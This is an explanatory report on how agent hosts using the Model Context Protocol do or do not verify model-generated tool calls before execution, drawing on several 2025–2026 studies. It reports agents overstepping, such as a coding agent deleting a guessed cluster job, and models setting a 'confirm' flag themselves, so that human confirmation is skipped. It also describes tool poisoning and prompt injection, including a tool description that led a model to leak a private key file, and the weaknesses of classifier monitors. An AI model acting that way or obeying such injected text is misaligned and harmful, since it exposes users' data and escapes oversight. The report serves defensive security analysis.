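# How agent hosts check, or fail to check, the tool calls that models generate

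## How a model's request becomes an action

An agent host is an application that runs a large language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Coding assistants such as Cursor and desktop chat programs such as Claude Desktop are agent hosts. The model produces only text. When a user wants to send an email, the model generates structured text, known as a tool call, that names an email tool and supplies an address, a subject and a message. The host then uses that tool to send the email.

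After the model writes a tool call and before the tool runs, the host can inspect the call and stop it. Some hosts forward every call unchanged. Others ask for the user's consent, or check only certain tools and values. The difference matters because much of the text that shapes a model's output comes from people the user has never dealt with, including those who write web pages, incoming emails and the tools themselves.

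Hosts commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The protocol's *Architecture overview* divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. A client is a component inside the host that holds the connection to one server, so a host with four servers has four clients. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) observes that developers often use "client" loosely for the whole application, but the protocol's term for the application is "host".

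### The path of one email

The Model Context Protocol's *Server concepts* gives the example of a user who is about to go on holiday and wants to send colleagues an out-of-office note. In this example, a calendar and email server offers a tool named `sendEmail`.

Before the model is involved, the host's client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns a definition of each tool, consisting of a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema. The schema declares, in machine-readable form, the tool's parameters (the fields it accepts) and their types. A schema for `sendEmail` might declare three parameters, `to`, `subject` and `body`, all of them text strings. An argument is the value passed for a parameter in a particular call, such as the team's address for `to`.

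The host combines the tool definitions from all its servers into one list and sends it to the model with the user's request, the earlier conversation and the host's own standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe this exchange for Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, which also add their built-in tools to the list. OpenAI's *Function calling* states that the definitions go into the system message, and Anthropic's *Define tools* describes an interface that also builds a system prompt from them. A server author's description of a tool therefore reaches the model as text next to the host's instructions, rather than through a protected channel.

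The model then generates either an ordinary reply or a tool call. For the holiday note, adapted from an example in the documentation of the Model Context Protocol, the call could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "sendEmail",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "team@work.example",
    "subject": "Out of Office",
    "body": "I am away until 22 June."
  }
}
```

At this point no email has been sent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It can describe sending an email, but only a tool can send one. The host has received a string, and its programmers decide whether the host parses the string and carries out the request, changes it, or discards it.

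If the host goes ahead, it finds the client connected to the server that provides `sendEmail`, and the client sends that server the tool's name and arguments. The server runs its code and sends the email. It then returns a result, perhaps a line confirming delivery, through the client to the host, which adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model may produce a final reply or another call, and the loop continues until it produces no more calls.

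The code that carries out a tool call can be very short. A sketch in the Model Context Protocol documentation has three working lines, which find the client for the tool, call the tool, and add the result to the conversation. A sketch leaves things out, but Majeed and colleagues reproduce code from NextChat, an open-source chat application, that does little more than write a log entry and forward the request.

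Some tools take a different route. A host's built-in tools, such as one that runs shell commands, need no outside server. Anthropic also runs web search and a few other tools on its own machines, and these calls usually finish before the application sees them. The host then can't stop them, so the model's provider has to do any checking.

### Where hostile text gets in

In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that a model reads, to make the model act against the user's wishes. It works because the model receives the user's request and other people's text in one stream, with no reliable marker of who wrote what. The software developer Simon Willison links it to the older idea of a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing the authority its user gave it.

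Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The host receives the malicious text when it collects the tool definitions, so a poisoned tool can influence the model without running. Its description can also change how the model uses a different, legitimate tool, which is called tool shadowing.

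Ordinary prompt injection tends to enter later on the path, for example when a tool returns the contents of a web page or an inbox. In either case the resulting call can be well formed. A `sendEmail` call that forwards private files to a thief has the same fields as one that tells colleagues about a holiday, and only the values of `to` and `body` differ.

### What a host can check before it forwards a call

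A host can test a call in at least six ways, and each depends on different information.

1. *Is the output well formed?* The host has to parse the text to find a tool name in it at all, so some check of this kind comes almost for free. Model providers can also improve the odds at the source. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls adhere to the declared schema, where otherwise the model's adherence is "best effort".

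2. *Does the named tool exist, and does it belong to the intended server?* OpenAI's sample code for an application with an email function raises an error at any function name it does not know. With several servers the name alone may not settle the matter. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification, tool names should be unique within a server, and two servers may each offer a `sendEmail`. The host can put an identifier in front of every tool name to keep them apart, but the name a server gives itself will not do for this purpose, because another server may use the same one.

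3. *Do the arguments fit the schema?* This test catches a missing subject line, a number where text belongs or, if the schema forbids extras, a field nobody declared. It has little to offer on content. If the schema asks only for a string, every email address in the world fits it.

4. *Are the values permitted?* Here the host applies a rule from outside the schema, such as a company's rule that an assistant may write only to addresses inside the company. An application can also take a value out of the model's hands altogether. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, and gives the case of a refund function whose order number comes from the program. By the same logic, a tool that only ever writes to the user's own team needs no `to` parameter, and injected text cannot redirect the email through a field that does not exist.

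5. *Do the values match what the user asked for?* A colleague in another department may have a permitted address and still be the wrong recipient. Neither the schema nor a list of allowed addresses contains the user's request, so this check requires someone or something to interpret the conversation. If a second model does the interpreting, its errors become part of the check.

6. *Has a person approved this exact call?* The confirmation has to come from outside the model. Some tools have a parameter, typically named `confirm`, that must be true before the tool will run. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, do not count such a flag as human confirmation when the model can set it, since the model can fill it in like any other argument.

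From here on, "parameter verification" means any check on a tool call's arguments that runs outside the model, happens before execution and can stop the call. A log entry does not count, however complete, and neither does a check of the tool's name alone.

The server can do some of this work. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs ("MUST"). An honest email server can reject a malformed address, and it can enforce its own limits on who may receive mail. The specification only recommends ("SHOULD") that clients, which in practice means the hosts around them, prompt the user before sensitive operations and show the inputs before sending the call. In technical standards, an implementer with good reasons may depart from a "SHOULD".

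The server is badly placed to do more because the call contains only a tool name, arguments and some technical metadata, with no record of what the user originally typed. Yao and colleagues point out that the server also cannot detect whether the host asked the user for approval. If an attacker runs the server, its validation offers no protection. The host is therefore the natural place to compare a call with the user's wishes, and the Model Context Protocol's architecture page assigns consent requirements and user authorization to the host.

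### When approval covers the arguments

An approval step holds the call until a person allows or denies it. In principle it can catch errors that no fixed rule anticipates, because the person knows what the request was. But it verifies the arguments only if the person sees them and the host then executes the call with those same values.

Code from ChatMCP, another open-source chat application, shows how a host can keep the values the same. In the extract that Majeed and colleagues print, the program stops at a dialog that the user cannot dismiss without making a choice. The dialog receives the pending call, and if the user allows it, the program sends the name and arguments held in that same call. No fresh output from the model comes in between. (Most of the applications in their study have no blocking approval step of any kind.)

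The host's interface determines whether the user sees the parameter values. Li and Gao describe hosts displaying a tool call either in an expanded view, which shows the tool's name, parameters and result, or in a collapsed view, which hides them. A user who consents from the collapsed view may know that the assistant wants to send an email but not to whom, in which case their consent does not cover the address.

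Approval can also cover more than a single call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares agent products and finds that some, including ChatGPT Actions and the LangChain framework's interrupt function, tie approval to the abstract tool rather than the literal command. LangChain's function also lets the user edit the parameters before approving, which gives the user control over the values as long as the edited version is the one that runs.

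With auto-approve settings, the user consents to tool calls in advance. The four hosts that Li and Gao surveyed ask before each call by default, but they also have an auto-run mode that covers either every tool or only those the user selects, depending on the host. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes such settings as suitable for "certain safe operations". That seems reasonable for a weather lookup. With `sendEmail`, however, the user has agreed before there is a recipient to review, so only the other checks can protect against a bad address.

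### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a system cannot complete a check. The service that holds a company's rules may not respond, or a call may need approval when nobody is available to give it. A system that runs the call anyway fails open, and one that refuses it fails closed.

Yao and colleagues give an example from the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers. One database server has a tool that deletes an entire database. The server first requests confirmation through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server send the user a question through the host. Hosts do not have to support elicitation, however, and when the host lacks it, this server fails open, meaning that it deletes the database without confirmation. A server that failed closed would return an error and leave the database alone. By default, Cline and LibreChat neither relay elicitation questions nor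 prompt the user before MCP tool calls, so with either host the deletion happens without a human decision.

The MCP specification does not settle which of the two a server should do when the host cannot ask. Programmers have made different choices, sometimes based on guesses about how the software on the other side behaves. In one server for QGIS, a mapping program, the developers turned confirmation off by default, reasoning that MCP clients already gate destructive calls.

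Hosts face the same choice when no user is present, for instance in an automated job. Yao and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex CLI this way against a small test server with a tool for deleting notes, and Codex CLI blocked the deletion because no one was there to approve it. Crush, another coding agent, asks for approval before ordinary calls when a user is present but approves them automatically in non-interactive runs.

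## Why hosts pass model output straight to the tool

A host needs very little code to hold a tool call until someone approves it. At this step, a few lines of code separate NextChat from ChatMCP, the two open-source chat applications whose code Majeed and colleagues reproduce.

NextChat logs the request before the call runs but doesn't wait for anyone to read the entry. The function that executes the call doesn't receive the user's message, so it can't check the request against what the user asked for.

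ChatMCP waits for the user to answer its dialog and discards the pending calls if the user cancels. It does not check the values, so if the user clicks "allow" without reading, the call goes to the tool unchecked, as it does in NextChat. Adopting the protocol's official software library does not add an approval step, since NextChat uses that library and has none. ChatMCP's developers wrote their own client.

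A dialog takes so little work to write that effort doesn't explain why most applications lack one. Majeed and colleagues read code but did not interview developers, so the developers' motives have to be inferred. The best evidence is the wording of the protocol, the limits on what a host can know, and the reasons vendors and server authors have published.

### What the specification asks of each side

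The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, requires servers to "validate all tool inputs" (MUST) but only recommends measures for clients (SHOULD). These include "Prompt for user confirmation on sensitive operations" and "Show tool inputs to the user before calling the server". The stated purpose of showing inputs is to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks. The first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024), made the same distinction between servers and clients.

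The specification may only make a recommendation because hosts vary so much. A host running an overnight job, for example, has no user to prompt. The protocol treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own, and it "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". A binding rule would also be hard to enforce, because a server receives the same message whether or not the host asked a user for approval.

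The same page does set requirements for clients on other matters. An optional feature lets a server have a parameter's value copied into an HTTP header, part of the metadata sent with a web request. If the declaration of such a header breaks the naming rules, a client that connects over HTTP MUST drop the whole tool. The page does not require the host to do anything when an email call contains a stranger's address.

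The recommendations to clients also leave much undefined. The Model Context Protocol tools page does not define "sensitive", and an earlier passage on the page recommends confirmation prompts "for operations" without that qualifier. The page does not require the host to send the values the user saw. It mentions checking arguments against the schema only indirectly, in a recommendation about how to resolve cross-references "when validating". This wording assumes that some hosts validate arguments but does not recommend that they do so.

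The specification's overview page has used stronger language. A 2025 copy in Glama's *Kintone MCP Server* contains the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, in a list of principles, and in technical standards of this kind only the capitalised word is binding. The tools page contains only the recommendation, so a developer who works from it can build a host like NextChat without breaking any mandatory rule on that page about approval.

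### What a general-purpose host knows about a tool

A programmer who writes a call to a library function knows what the values are for, but the programmers of a host often don't know this about the calls a model generates. Majeed and colleagues classed 59.5% of the applications in their study as general-purpose, usually chatbots to which users attach whatever servers they like. The developers of such a chatbot can't write a rule that caps refunds, because they don't know whether anyone will connect a refund tool.

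Some values make sense only to the server. In an example from the protocol's documentation, one shopping tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model then passes to a second tool that adds an item. To the host, the identifier is just a string, and only the server can tell whether the basket exists and who owns it. The documentation advises servers with logged-in users to check the caller's authorization on every call. The protocol keeps no session that could connect the two calls. Akamai, which sells security services, lists this stateless design among the features of the July 2026 revision that leave developers to build critical security boundaries themselves.

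Forwarding a doubtful call can also look harmless because the protocol lets the model recover from mistakes. If the model tries to book a flight for a past date, the server returns an error explaining the problem, and the client should pass it to the model so that it can try again. This works well when the server is trustworthy and the model has simply made a mistake, and repeating the server's check in the host would then add little. But it doesn't protect against a harmful call that the server accepts.

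The host has one description of acceptable arguments, the schema, but it gets the schema from the server. The schema arrives in the same message as the tool's name and description, and the server may change its list of tools later. An attacker who runs a server therefore writes the rules that the host would use to check calls to it. Li and Gao showed this with a tool that adds two numbers. They gave it a third parameter for free text and a description that led the model to fill this parameter with the contents of a private key file, and the resulting call matched the schema.

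Annotations, the labels a server uses to mark a tool as read-only or destructive, have the same weakness. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the tools page has no equivalent warning about schemas.

These limits prevent the host from using many fixed rules, but it can still compare a call with what the user wrote. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks calls that it classifies as dangerous or unauthorized. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed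 auto mode to block such a call because the user may have meant a different job. The check does not need a list of valid job names in advance.

In Anthropic's test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. A general-purpose host can check arguments against a request without knowing the tool in advance, but Anthropic acknowledges that this check isn't reliable enough to replace careful review when the stakes are high.

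### Whose decision the host carries out

Li and Gao observe that many hosts run whatever call the model returns, assuming that the model's decision is correct and safe. But strangers' text can influence the output, so the host may be using the user's files and accounts on a stranger's behalf.

Developers may see running the wrong tool as a malfunction rather than a security failure. Li and Gao reported to Cursor that the application could run a tool from a different server than the one the model had chosen, and Cursor classified this as a functional issue. This is weak evidence, since it is a single reply about one bug.

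The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

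The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to access the billing file, but it needed to check whether the user did. Complete mediation, the principle that every access must pass a check, would therefore not have saved the file.

Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority apart, and he finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject any file name in the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

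His own solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it, so the trick fails even without a list of forbidden names.

An agent host is in a similar position to the compiler. When it runs `sendEmail`, it uses the user's account, but the address in `to` may come from a web page that the model has read. The compiler received the debugging file's name separately from the name of its own statistics file, which its programmers had written into the code. The host, however, receives an address with no mark showing whether the model took it from the user's request or from injected text. So unless the host tracks where each value came from, it cannot simply specify whose authority applies, as Tymshare's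 repair required.

Hardy's objection also applies to lists of forbidden values, because the same address can be right in one call and wrong in the next. OpenAI advises that the application fill in the values it already has, which comes closest to a capability, but a general-purpose chatbot seldom has the intended target in advance.

(The protocol's documentation also uses Hardy's term for a narrower problem. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) applies it to proxy servers that connect to outside services, where an attacker may exploit consent that a user gave earlier. That flaw concerns login permissions, and checking the arguments of tool calls would not remove it.)

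### The cost of asking

Every approval prompt takes some of the user's attention. Anthropic uses the term approval fatigue for the point at which people stop looking closely at what they approve. It first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are probably safe, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But they may reject a plan because it is unhelpful, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

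Anthropic also had a research vendor test people's attention to permission prompts. The vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because their own code wasn't at risk. Anthropic published the result in support of making the classifier the default.

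Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, or those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`, which in practice permits almost any program. OpenAI also argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for authorization.

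The consequences also appear outside the vendors' own data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For instance, a prompt that shows `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

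Better prompts could therefore ease some of the burden. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. The most informative displays, which preview a change or lay out a plan, appear with file edits and plan approvals. Refusing a request may not end the interruptions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. The study also cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

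Stricter defaults would add to the prompts users face. Yao and colleagues paired 25 open-source applications with a sample of server tools and calculated what would happen if each application asked before using any tool that its server had not labelled read-only or non-destructive. For tools that an automated scan had flagged as possibly destructive but closer review found were not, the share of pairs in which the user faces a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The calculation counts pairs of applications and tools, not calls, so it does not show how many prompts a user would see in a day.

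These are good reasons not to ask the user to approve every call, and they explain why a developer might leave out the approval step. But they do little to justify having no checks at all, because a host can compare arguments with a schema, or a recipient with a company's list of permitted addresses, without interrupting anyone.

### Leaving the check to someone else

Some host developers omit a check because they expect another party to perform it. They have good reason to rely on the server. Its developers know what the tool does and which values are valid, and a rule that the server enforces protects the users of every host that connects to it. The server can also recognise and reject a basket identifier that belongs to someone else, which the host cannot do.

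The server can't make up for missing host checks on its own, because it never sees the user's request and may belong to the attacker. The protocol's design principles, as copied in Tangled's *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*, also state that "Servers should be extremely easy to build" and assign complex orchestration to host applications. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation step (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). Those servers may still validate their inputs, but validation wouldn't stop a valid request to delete the wrong database.

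Making servers stricter would not be enough either. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every destructive tool without its own approval channel refused to run until the user answered a question sent through the host. With the 25 applications, 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal, because most of the applications don't show such questions to the user. Servers would even refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the host's own dialog, because a server can't detect that approval.

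Makers of agent software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build their own hosts, have a better reason to delegate checking. They don't know whether the finished program will have a user at a screen or run unattended overnight, or whether its tools will look up the weather or delete databases. The application's developer can know both. Of the 16 SDKs that Yao and colleagues examined, 12 offer either an approval option or a hook, which lets developers insert code that runs before each call.

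However, all 16 leave approval off by default, so a developer who follows the minimal example gets a host that forwards calls without approval. The argument is also weaker for general-purpose applications, because their developers know little more about the eventual tools than the SDK's maintainers did. The decision then passes to users, who may not realise they have to make it.

The host and the server can both fail to check a call, as with the database server described earlier. Yao and colleagues also cite a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, whose confirmation rules fail open by default. In its default setup, the OpenAI Agents SDK neither relays a server's questions nor requires approval before calling tools on MCP servers, so a developer who connects it to the Kubernetes server gets no confirmation prompt from either.

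## Which hosts ask before running a call

Most open-source applications built on the Model Context Protocol run a tool call without waiting for consent. Majeed and colleagues classified 1,723 such applications on GitHub in 2026 and found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of them. Weaker controls are more common. In 77.2% of the applications, the user can enable or disable servers or tools on a list, and 90.8% keep a log. They found neither an approval step nor a list in 20.0%.

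### Lists, logs and approval steps

An enable/disable list blocks some calls. AstrBot, one of the applications in the study, has a dashboard switch for each server, and the model can't use a server that the user has switched off. But the list checks only which server or tool is called, so once a user has enabled `sendEmail`, the list allows every call to it, whoever the recipient is.

Logging doesn't block anything, and the study counts an application as logging if it records any part of its MCP activity at the normal level of detail, even just the connection to a server. Some of the 90.8% that qualify may therefore keep no record of the arguments. The most common arrangement, in 40.0% of the applications, is a log and a list without an approval step. Another 16.4% have only a log, and 3.5% have none of the three controls.

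These counts come from GPT-5 mini, which classified each application from a selection of its files. The researchers developed the categories by labelling 50 applications by hand. They also checked the model's labels for 30 random applications and found that 93.1% to 100% were right, depending on the category. Even if the labels for approval steps were only 93.1% accurate and every error were a missed approval step, fewer than half of the applications would have one.

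The definition of an approval step matters more than these errors. An application qualifies if its code contains a prompt that holds the call, even if the prompt doesn't show the arguments, so users may not be able to check an email's recipient in all of the 37.2% that qualify. The study did not cover automatic checks, such as comparing arguments with a schema, so an application without an approval step may still have some. Also, 9.7% of the applications are infrastructure, such as proxies that manage servers, and may have no user to ask.

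An application may also ship with its approval step switched off. Majeed and colleagues say that 5ire, a chat application, asks before each tool call and offers options to allow the tool always, once or never. Yao and colleagues list 5ire as having no approval step by default. Both descriptions could be right if 5ire ships with the prompt off, or if its code changed between the two studies. Neither paper discusses the difference.

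### The default in 41 popular hosts

Yao and colleagues studied how 41 open-source hosts handle an ordinary MCP call under default settings. When choosing hosts, they favoured the projects with the most GitHub stars in each category. They considered a fresh installation with a user present for the 25 applications, and the minimal use shown in the documentation for the 16 SDKs.

An AI coding agent traced the call through a fixed version of each host's source code. A second agent from a different vendor independently traced 20 of the hosts and found the same outcome for each.

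| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user | 7 (Continue, Crush, Gemini CLI, Jan, Kimi Code CLI, VS Code, Zed) | 0 |
| Decides from annotations whether to prompt | 1 (Codex CLI) | 0 |
| Uses a model classifier | 1 (Qwen Code) | 0 |
| Has no approval step | 16 | 16 |

Even the seven hosts that prompt the user make a few exceptions. VS Code skips the prompt for tools marked read-only and for servers that run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Crush exempts five tools from one Docker product. Qwen Code started as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers replaced the prompt with a second model that decides whether a call may run.

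In the matrix, hosts that run in a command line or a code editor are more likely to prompt by default than other applications. Six of these 11 hosts do, and only opencode, Cline and Kilo Code have no approval step. Of the other 14 applications, which are mostly chat programs and workflow platforms, including LibreChat, Open WebUI, n8n and Dify, only Jan prompts. Yao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Coding agents run shell commands and edit files, so their developers may have needed an approval dialog before they added MCP support.

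Three of the hosts without an approval step have narrower checks. LobeHub asks the user before running blacklisted shell commands or using paths to credential files. Cherry Studio asks before running listed tools on its own filesystem server, which is off by default. Kilo Code asks in its "plan" and "ask" modes. In the hosts' default modes, none of these checks catches an ordinary deletion through a server the user has added.

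Eight of the 25 applications (32%) have a fixed rule that a person decides whether ordinary calls run. The figure in the larger study is 37.2%, but the two are not directly comparable because the larger study counts approval steps that exist anywhere in the code, while the smaller one covers popular applications and counts only the steps a new user gets.

### Running the hosts

Reading source code can miss behavior that occurs only at runtime, so Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts. They connected each to a small test server with a tool named `delete_note`, which removes an entry from a list held in memory. The task, which was harmless, was to delete the note titled "old draft".

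They prepared three versions of the server:

- The annotation version labelled the tool destructive but did nothing else to protect the note.
- The elicitation version asked the user through the host and refused to delete the note if the host couldn't relay the question.
- The flag version required the call to include `confirm` with the value true.

With the annotation version, opencode and four SDKs (the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain's MCP adapters, mcp-use and fast-agent) deleted the note without asking the user. With the flag version, the model set `confirm` to true itself in all five hosts. None of the hosts deleted the note with the elicitation version. Fast-agent showed the server's question to the user. The other four hosts did not support elicitation, so the server refused their requests to delete the note.

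With a user present, Crush and Codex CLI each asked for approval first, and if the user cancelled, the server received no call.

The live results matched the reading of the code, except that opencode's source code supported elicitation and version 1.19.5, the release the researchers ran, did not. The live runs covered only five of the 32 hosts without an approval step, so the result for the other 27 is based on source code alone.

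### Annotations rarely lead to a prompt

Under the protocol, a tool counts as destructive if its server has not annotated it. A host that followed this default would ask before running unannotated tools and might not ask before running tools annotated as safe.

Codex CLI comes closest to this. It prompts unless the tool's annotations describe it as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and confined to a closed system. In 39 of the other 40 hosts, a destructive label changed nothing in the path that Yao and colleagues traced. Hosts that prompt do so anyway, and hosts that don't prompt ignore the label. (The remaining host is Qwen Code, where the classifier decides.)

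Codex CLI also asks about unlabelled tools, so even there a server author gains little from truthfully labelling a tool "destructive". A "safe" label has more effect because it can remove the prompt, as a read-only label does in VS Code. Honest server authors can use such labels to spare users unnecessary questions, but an attacker who runs a server could also use them to avoid the prompt.

Some hosts show annotations to the user without acting on them. Cline added a "read-only" badge in November 2026 for tools whose servers declare them read-only, according to Releasebot's *Cline Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the notes that Cline's developers publish. The badge may help a user decide which tools to enable, but it repeats the server's own description.

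### What servers do on their own

A server can ask before running a call even if the host doesn't. To find out how often servers do, Yao and colleagues took 1,000 repositories from the official MCP registry: the 200 with the most stars and 800 chosen at random. They called a tool destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages (as `sendEmail` would), move money or run arbitrary commands.

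Language models labelled a sample of 366 tools, marking 269 as destructive. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels, and their labels for the type of confirmation matched the models' for 58. Their labels differed from the models' somewhat more often on whether a tool was destructive. Each time, the models had labelled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

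An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation of their own. About 70% of all destructive tools have neither a confirmation nor a destructive label, and about 20% have only the label. In another 8.9%, the model can satisfy the confirmation itself, for instance by setting a flag. Only 0.5% will not run unless a person has answered.

The split between 70% and 20% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88% for the larger share. The automated scan missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full, and the correction for these missed tools depends on a few repositories. The 90% total is steadier, staying between 87% and 91% when any one of the repositories with missed tools is left out.

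A flag that the model can set offers little protection because models set it readily. In 160 runs from the study's prompt injection tests, the user asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete a particular note from a server with such a flag. In 135 of these runs, the model set `confirm` to true on its first call for that note, without asking the user and before the server had requested confirmation. This was harmless because the user wanted the note deleted, but the flag had not led to a human decision.

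### When the host cannot relay the question

Elicitation is the only way within the protocol for a server to ask a person for input. Few servers use it. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mention it, and 19 contain a total of 168 tools that ask by default before a destructive action.

If the host can't relay the question, 130 of the 168 tools can still run without an answer from a person. Of these, 30 run immediately, and 100 run if a flag is set, which the model can do itself. The other 38 refuse to run. A user whose host supports elicitation would see a question from any of the 168 tools and might reasonably assume that the server always waits for an answer.

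According to the matrix by Yao and colleagues, only eight of the 41 hosts show elicitation requests to the user by default. Six SDKs show them only if the application's developer writes a handler, the code that displays the request.

Some tools request approval outside the protocol, for example by opening a web page where the user must confirm the action. This works with any host because the request doesn't pass through the host, but it is rare in the sample.

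### How the two sides combine

Either the host or the server can ask a person to approve a call, so neither set of figures alone shows how often nobody is asked. Yao and colleagues therefore paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen under the default settings.

The database server described earlier asks before deleting a database but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question. VS Code prompts the user before running the call. Goose doesn't prompt for MCP calls, but it does show elicitation requests, so the server's question reaches the user. LibreChat does neither, so the server deletes the database without asking.

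Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs have no enforced approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9%. The server asks the user in 2.9%, either through elicitation or outside the protocol, and refuses in 0.4%. Qwen Code's classifier decides in most of the rest. Including the SDKs raises the share without enforced approval to 74.9%.

The host's default determines most of these outcomes. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and everything the servers do lowers the unapproved share only to 60.7%. The researchers therefore project a much larger gain from changing host defaults than from adding support for elicitation.

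A server can label a tool as destructive or request confirmation from the user, but this protects the user only if the host prompts for approval when it sees the label or displays the request. Hosts usually lack this support. If a host has no approval step, calls run without confirmation unless the server requests it, and most servers never do.

The calculation behind the 60.7% gives a little-used application the same weight as VS Code, and it counts each tool according to the sample's design rather than how often people use it. It also ignores users who have turned approval on or off. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of actual destructive calls that run without approval. That share could be much lower if the hosts that prompt have more users, though auto-approve settings would raise it.

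### Closed-source products

The result also depends on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source applications (Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Junie, Kiro, LM Studio and Devin Desktop) lowers the unapproved share for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%, almost exactly what it would be if none of the seven ran a destructive tool without approval. Yao and colleagues could not read these products' code and relied on their documentation, so the lower figure assumes that the products behave as their vendors describe.

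When a call doesn't count as unapproved, a classifier rather than a person may have approved it. The calculation puts calls that a classifier decides in a separate category, and some vendors have begun to replace prompts with classifiers. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In October it said it would extend this default to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

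Cursor's default has also changed. Li and Gao found in 2025 that Cursor asked before each call by default. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded a new page on "run modes" for shell commands, MCP calls and web fetches. The page lists "Auto-review" as the default and describes how a classifier behaves.

If a product moves from permission prompts to a classifier, fewer calls reach a person, but the 47.5% stays the same. Users are safer if the classifier does better than a tired user clicking "allow", as it did in Anthropic's own test.

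### Why two studies disagree about Cline

Li and Gao report that Cline, like the other three hosts they surveyed, by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. But the matrix by Yao and colleagues lists Cline as having no approval step. The most likely explanation is that Cline changed between the two studies.

In mid-2025, a Cline user had to change two settings to avoid the approval prompt. A how-to post from that June, *ClineでMCPサーバのアクションをauto-approveする* (2025), describes turning on "Use MCP servers" in the auto-approve menu and then turning on auto-approval for the individual tool. PolicyLayer, a vendor of MCP policy tools, says the list of auto-approved tools is empty by default, so every call needs manual approval. Both accounts fit what Li and Gao found.

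Cline's developers then simplified the controls. In October, Baumann (2025) announced in *Cline v3.35* that auto-approve was "now always enabled by default" and that the menu's main switch was gone. This probably isn't the change in question, because separate settings remained for different kinds of action, and users seem to have had to opt in each MCP tool until the following summer.

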